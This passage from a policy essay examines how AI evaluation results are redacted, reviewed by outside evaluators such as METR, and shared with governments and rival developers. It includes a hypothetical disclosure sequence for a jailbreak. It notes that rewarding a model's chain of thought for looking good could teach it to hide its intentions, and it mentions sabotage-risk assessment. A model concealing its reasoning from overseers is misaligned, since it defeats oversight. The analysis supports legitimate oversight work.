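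METR found the overall balance reasonable but asked for more information on two points. Anthropic had removed the evidence it used to rule out dramatic differences in capability between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4, and between Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. METR thought readers needed at least a summary. The final version discloses that Anthropic gave METR an estimate of the increase in "effective compute", the amount of computation needed to reach the same performance with a fixed set of algorithms. It also includes some details of how Opus 4.1 differs from Opus 4. METR said the redactions on these two points were the only ones material to its assessment, and thought it appropriate to keep the estimates and remaining details private.

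METR publicly agreed that the low risk also applied to Opus 4.1, and it disclosed that this conclusion relied on redacted information, which the public can't see. METR could read the redacted text but could not directly verify the compute estimates in it.

The most useful discovery came from a checklist of assumptions that METR had asked Anthropic to confirm, not from a redacted passage. One assumption was that training had not rewarded the model for making its chain of thought look good. Such training could teach a model to hide its intentions. Anthropic first replied that there had been a negligible amount. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. An evaluator that had only compared the two versions of the report would have missed this, because the error was in Anthropic's own understanding.

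METR still can't publish Anthropic's answers to the checklist. It tried to test the answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them, but had completed only one interview by the time it published. That employee's account showed no substantial inconsistencies with the answers, but a single interview offers only a little reassurance.

The review also went through several drafts. An earlier version listed 17 minor and six significant issues, while the published one lists nine minor and three significant. Some of those 12 were new, so at least 11 of the original 23 had been removed. Anthropic had addressed many of METR's points by changing its report. METR published both sets of numbers, so readers can see how much changed in private.

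A non-disclosure agreement gave Anthropic the right to review METR's text before publication. METR says that Anthropic changed nothing and that both sides understood the review was meant to prevent leaks, not to approve conclusions. That understanding was informal, so METR depended partly on Anthropic's goodwill. The October 2026 agreement replaced it with a written right for METR to publish without approval.

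METR (2026) received an unredacted version of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and published two versions of its review, with an appendix explaining how they differ. METR also reviewed a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, for which it saw five passages that the public version leaves out and received answers to more than two dozen questions.

Bowman and colleagues had described the 2025 report as practice for possible obligations under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its main safety policy. Version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, provides for public reviews of risk reports in certain circumstances by outside reviewers who have unredacted or minimally redacted access. Allowing minimal redaction is the weak point, because reviewers can't apply METR's materiality test to a passage that Anthropic has hidden from them as well as from the public.

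### Disclosing the limits

An evaluator that can't publish everything can still explain why. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, sets minimum conditions for independent tests in its 2025 standard, AEF-1. According to Adan and colleagues, the standard requires an evaluator to have control over the scope of its work, its methods and the presentation of its results. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists the evaluator's identity, limits on access and constraints on publication among the topics the standard covers. The standard also requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, such as financial dependence on the developer.

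Staff of METR, Transluce and AVERI helped write AEF-1, so evaluators are partly setting their own terms. But the disclosure requirements bind evaluators as well as developers, and an evaluator that depended on one company's fees would have to disclose that. Charnock and colleagues think standards like this could also save time by leaving less to negotiate before each test.

OpenAI's contract excerpts conflict with this standard. If the contract makes its own terms confidential, an evaluator needs OpenAI's permission to disclose its publication constraints. The simplest fix would be a clause that always allows the evaluator to state who reviewed its text, what they could change, and whether they changed anything, since these disclosures would reveal nothing about the model.

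OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists what frontier assessments increasingly need to disclose, including the system tested, the tools available to it, the methods used to draw out its abilities, the resources available and the checks on the results. These details would help a reader judge the quality of a test. The list doesn't include what the evaluator asked for and didn't get, or who approved the text.

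Brundage and his co-authors want the auditor to report such gaps when describing the audit's scope. If the auditor left out a risk or a type of information, the report should give the reason, such as a lack of resources or a refusal of access. The reason matters because a missing biology test may mean only that the auditor had no biologists, while a refusal suggests that the developer wanted to protect a trade secret or hide a bad result.

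A developer can also limit what an evaluator publishes by controlling the evaluator's notes. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* warns that too much developer control over these notes could undermine the assessment or its credibility. If the developer can delete notes before the evaluator leaves the building, some findings will never reach a draft, and readers will see no redaction marks where those findings would have been.

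### A test for a redacted report

A reader can test a redacted report by imagining the worst thing each gap could contain and asking whether the conclusion would still hold.

1. Find the gaps. If the report doesn't mark them, and nobody outside the company has confirmed that the marks are complete, treat the conclusion as the developer's own claim.
2. Fill each gap with the worst content that fits its description. "How we filter training data" leaves little room for a failed safety test, while "commercially sensitive information" could cover almost anything.
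3. If that content would overturn the conclusion, look for an outsider who has read the passage and has stated publicly whether it matters.
4. Check whether the outsider was free to publish the opposite answer. Look for who approved the text, whether the developer could have withdrawn, and who controls the outsider's future access.

The 2025 sabotage report left out details about Claude Opus 4.1. At worst, they would show a large jump in ability over Opus 4, which would undermine the claim that the low risk applied to both models. METR read the details, called them material and still agreed with the claim. Anthropic could review METR's text but changed nothing in it, though METR had reason to want further access, which could have made it less critical. A reader who trusts METR can accept the conclusion about Opus 4.1. OpenAI's summary of the 2026 monitoring test has undisclosed redactions,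 so a reader can't work out the worst that the missing content could be.

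## What goes to governments and rival developers?

Some findings that developers keep out of public reports still reach governments and other developers. These recipients can act on problems that an evaluator can usually only report. A government can warn hospitals and power companies, and it can test a model against weapons secrets that most private evaluators may not hold. A rival developer can check its own model for the same weakness and fix it.

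A government institute that tests several developers' models holds findings about all of them, which makes it an attractive target for foreign spies. Disclosure laws may also cover its files. In the United States, anyone can request federal records under the Freedom of Information Act. The act exempts classified material and confidential commercial information, but officials and sometimes courts have to decide what those exemptions cover. A rival developer can use what it learns from shared results to compete.

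### Matching the information to the recipient

In 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to be open about how they assess risks except where openness would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit. They also agreed to give more detailed information to trusted actors such as their home governments. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) considers who should receive which information. It covers what a company knows before it trains a model, not test results, but much of its reasoning applies to both.

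For example, Belfield suggests that a company could publicly state whether its security meets its commitments. Its home government could also learn which of RAND's security levels the company has reached and what precautions it takes with buildings, staff and computers. Only the government would get these details, because they could help an intruder and the government might help stop one.

A recipient that gets several facts can check them against each other. The length of a training run, the computing power and the amount of data should all roughly fit the capability the developer expects, and a mismatch would prompt questions. A government could check test results in a similar way. If a developer forecast that a model would reach a danger threshold but its tests then put the model far below that threshold, officials would have reason to ask how thorough the tests were.

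Belfield is more cautious about sharing with competitors. Companies that privately pass commercially sensitive information to selected rivals may raise competition concerns, but publishing it or giving it to a government should not. Companies can reduce these concerns by sharing only what is necessary, or by going through a third party or a government process.

The paper is less helpful in the hardest cases. For most of the facts that companies consider commercially sensitive, it concludes that someone must weigh the drawbacks of sharing against the benefits. It also relies on home governments as trusted recipients, and does not say what a developer should do when its own government objects to sharing results with another government.

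### Access for the British and American institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute tests models before release under voluntary arrangements with developers. In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute their newest models until the US government had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg.

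Anthropic did not give the institute Claude Mythos 5.1, which it said was available only to a set of US organisations. The institute's director told a parliamentary committee that the institute still had early access to some of the most capable models and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. On 11 October, *The Telegraph* reported that the Trump administration had dropped the request. Neither the administration nor the companies had commented when Reuters covered the story (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026).

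A model that is good at hacking can expose flaws in American systems, and the request was meant to give US officials time to secure those systems before partners saw the model. But waiting delays a second set of tests that might catch something the first missed. The American institute has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

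That institute was until recently the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their 2024 agreements, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, and developers often gave it models with reduced safeguards or none.

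The agreements allow testing in classified environments, and evaluators from across government may take part. A developer that signs with one institute may therefore be sharing with several agencies, each with its own staff and computers. CAISI says the agreements support information-sharing and voluntary product improvements, which implies that developers learn at least some of the results in return.

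In June President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), that gave security agencies a larger role. It tells them to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence from communications, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can volunteer such a model for government testing for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Thirty days is about 21 working days, roughly five times what SecureBio had with Astra.

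The order calls for suitable terms on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and nondisclosure, but leaves agencies to write them. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the White House finalised the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September.

CAISI has also stopped publishing its findings. In June, unnamed sources in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* said officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the order. CAISI had also been told to take down its May announcement. Associated Press later reported that the centre, now called CAISSI, had stopped publishing its research and that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute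 the centre's findings to please the industry. But OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support, so at least one developer seems to find its work useful.

### Findings the developer can't see

The June order provides for sharing classified assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a developer may not see the results for its own model. A developer's staff generally can't read a classified result without a security clearance, even if they trained the model.

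Classification has already kept some findings about nuclear weapons from an AI developer. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency that maintains the country's nuclear warheads, has tested Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. According to the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Anthropic runs no nuclear evaluations of its own. To protect sensitive nuclear information, the agency gives the company only high-level metrics and guidance.

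An engineer who knows only that a model did badly can't tell which answers caused concern, or whether the same problem will reappear in the next version. As a partial solution, the agency wrote a list of warning signs that Anthropic's staff could read, and the two organizations used it to build a filter that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that the filter was 96% accurate in preliminary tests.

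Engineers learn from the list what to block, but not the physics behind it. They would have trouble judging a question the list doesn't cover, and would have to ask the agency about each new kind. Employing a few people with clearances would help, though someone who had read the full results still couldn't explain to uncleared colleagues why a particular fix was necessary.

Secrecy also makes the government's own mistakes harder to catch. Under the June order, the NSA sets the threshold for hacking ability and decides which models have crossed it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside the process validates the result, and proposes federally funded research centres as assessors. These centres don't depend on developers' money, and they already have secure facilities, so they could give a second opinion without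 publishing any secrets.

### What the European Commission can demand

The European Commission relies less on developers' goodwill. Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets it require the provider of a general-purpose model to hand over its technical documentation and any other information needed to check compliance with the act. If that isn't enough, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask for access through an API or other technical means, including source code.

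A company that refuses, or supplies misleading information, can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026.

In return, Article 78 requires the authorities to protect trade secrets and source code, ask only for data that is strictly necessary, keep it secure, and delete it when they no longer need it. These limits are sensible, but the Commission will usually be the first to judge what is necessary. It could also end up holding sensitive files from every major developer that sells in Europe, which would make a single breach there unusually damaging.

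The Commission can obtain from a developer only what the developer has. If a US agency tests a model and classifies the result, the developer may have only a summary to hand over. The Commission could run its own test, but for a test related to nuclear weapons it would need specialists who know the relevant secrets, and most of them work for national governments.

### What rivals tell one another

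Six rival developers share some findings with each other voluntarily. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* announced that all its member firms had signed an agreement covering three categories of information:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws that could compromise a model's safety or security, such as jailbreaks.
- Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it. Members might share who is behind an attack, or how it works.
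- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons, hacking, or acting autonomously.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists the members as Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The list excludes xAI and all Chinese developers, though the Forum intends to try sharing with other companies. xAI did sign September's White House Accord (Infosecurity Magazine, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), but the six signatories agreed to meet regularly on safety standards, which is far less than exchanging test results.

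The Forum's agreement restricts the information to members, who can use it only for safety or security purposes, such as improving safeguards, designing evaluations, or making training data that closes a known safety gap. The Forum says its legal and technical arrangements keep exchanges confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. Its announcements summarise the agreement but don't reproduce it, so outsiders can't see what happens to a member that breaks the terms.

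The limits on use would be easier to apply to a warning about a jailbreak than to one about a capability. Suppose one developer warns the others that its model can now plan several days of laboratory work without help. A rival's engineers may use the warning to design a safety test, but they would also learn that such a model is possible, and nobody could later tell whether that knowledge had influenced their ordinary research.

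In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum reported in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* that members had shared the kinds of information the agreement covers, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum said this had supported members' efforts to make their models safer, and that it had used the agreement to develop guidance on prompts with both harmless and harmful uses in biology and cybersecurity.

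The update contains no figures, so outsiders can't tell how many findings members exchanged, which companies contributed, or whether anyone fixed a weakness sooner as a result. The examples are all about weaknesses and defences, so members may have shared much less about dangerous capabilities, the category closest to dangerous-capability evaluation results.

Outside reporting offers some confirmation that the channel works. In April 2026, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to detect attempts by Chinese competitors to copy their models through distillation. OpenAI confirmed its part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*.

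But developers have a commercial reason to cooperate against copying. US officials have estimated that unauthorised distillation costs American developers billions of dollars a year in profit, according to one of Bloomberg's sources, so each company gains if the others help it catch the culprits. A developer that tells its rivals about a dangerous ability in its own unreleased model gets no such benefit and reveals how far it has got. Members' cooperation against copying is therefore weak evidence about whether they share their most sensitive test results.

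### Sharing and reporting

The Forum's May 2026 brief distinguishes this voluntary sharing from incident reporting. Companies share information continuously and in several directions, usually before anything has gone wrong. An incident report is a formal notice to an authority after an event has met a defined threshold, and a law or agreement usually requires it. Incident response is separate from both and consists of containing the damage and recovering from it.

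A jailbreak that a tester finds would normally go through the voluntary channel. If a criminal used the same jailbreak in an attack, the developer might have to report it. In October 2026 Trump's AI task force said that developers must report security incidents with their models, according to The Straits Times. The break-ins during Irregular's tests would presumably count as incidents, but it is less clear whether a near miss would.

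The Forum warns that companies will share less if sharing can trigger a duty to report. This is plausible, but the position also suits an industry body whose members would have to write the reports. If voluntary sharing were exempt from reporting rules, a company could tell its rivals about a serious event and do nothing more. It would be better to make the duty depend only on the event. Sharing would then create no extra duty, and a developer would have to report a qualifying break-in whether or not it had told its rivals.

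The brief also cautions against deadlines that a company can meet only if it has already found the cause of an incident. A short first notice followed by a fuller report would address that objection without leaving officials uninformed for weeks.

### One weakness in four models

Suppose an outside evaluator finds that formatting a question in an unusual way gets Heron, the invented model, to answer dangerous questions about biology. The evaluator tries the same format on public models from four other developers, and it works on three. A reasonable order for telling people would be as follows.

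1. Heron's developer hears on the same day, with the full method and the transcripts, because nobody else can fix Heron. The developer might dismiss the finding or treat it as a problem with Heron alone. If the evaluator's contract makes its findings confidential, it may not be free to warn the others, so the contract should say in advance that it can.

2. The other three affected developers hear within a day or two, before Heron's fix is ready. They need a working example, but not Heron's scores or the design of its filters. Heron's developer might prefer to wait, so that no rival can demonstrate the flaw while it still works. But if attackers have a 2% chance each day of finding the weakness themselves, a two-week wait gives them about a 25% chance of finding it while those three models are unprotected. If each of the three developers has a 1% chance of leaking the warning, telling them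 adds a risk of about 3%. Were the two outcomes equally harmful, waiting would make sense only if the attackers' daily chance was below about 0.2%. A different problem arises if one of the three isn't a member of the Forum, because someone then has to find a secure contact there first.

3. Government institutes hear at about the same time as the other developers. They can test whether the fixes work, approach companies outside the Forum, and warn DNA suppliers to watch for suspicious orders without describing the method. If someone is already exploiting the weakness, they should hear on the first day. One danger is that an agency classifies the finding and the developers can no longer discuss it freely. Another is that an intelligence service would rather keep the weakness open for its own use, a choice the US government already makes about some software flaws. Telling the developers first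 makes both outcomes less likely to prevent a fix.

4. Regulators receive a formal report if the law requires one. If nobody has exploited the weakness, there may be no incident to report. The developers might also disagree about whether it qualifies, in which case a regulator could receive one report about a weakness in four models and assume that it affects only one. A report sent before anyone understands the cause could lead officials to the wrong remedy.

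5. The public hears once the four developers have fixed their models, or on a date set at the start. The announcement can name the models and describe the weakness in general terms, leaving out the layout itself. If one developer takes three months, the other three have to choose between staying silent and exposing its users. If one of the models has open weights, copies that people have already downloaded will stay vulnerable, and even a general description might help someone rediscover the method. The evaluator could then publish how often the weakness worked and give the method only to researchers who are building defences.
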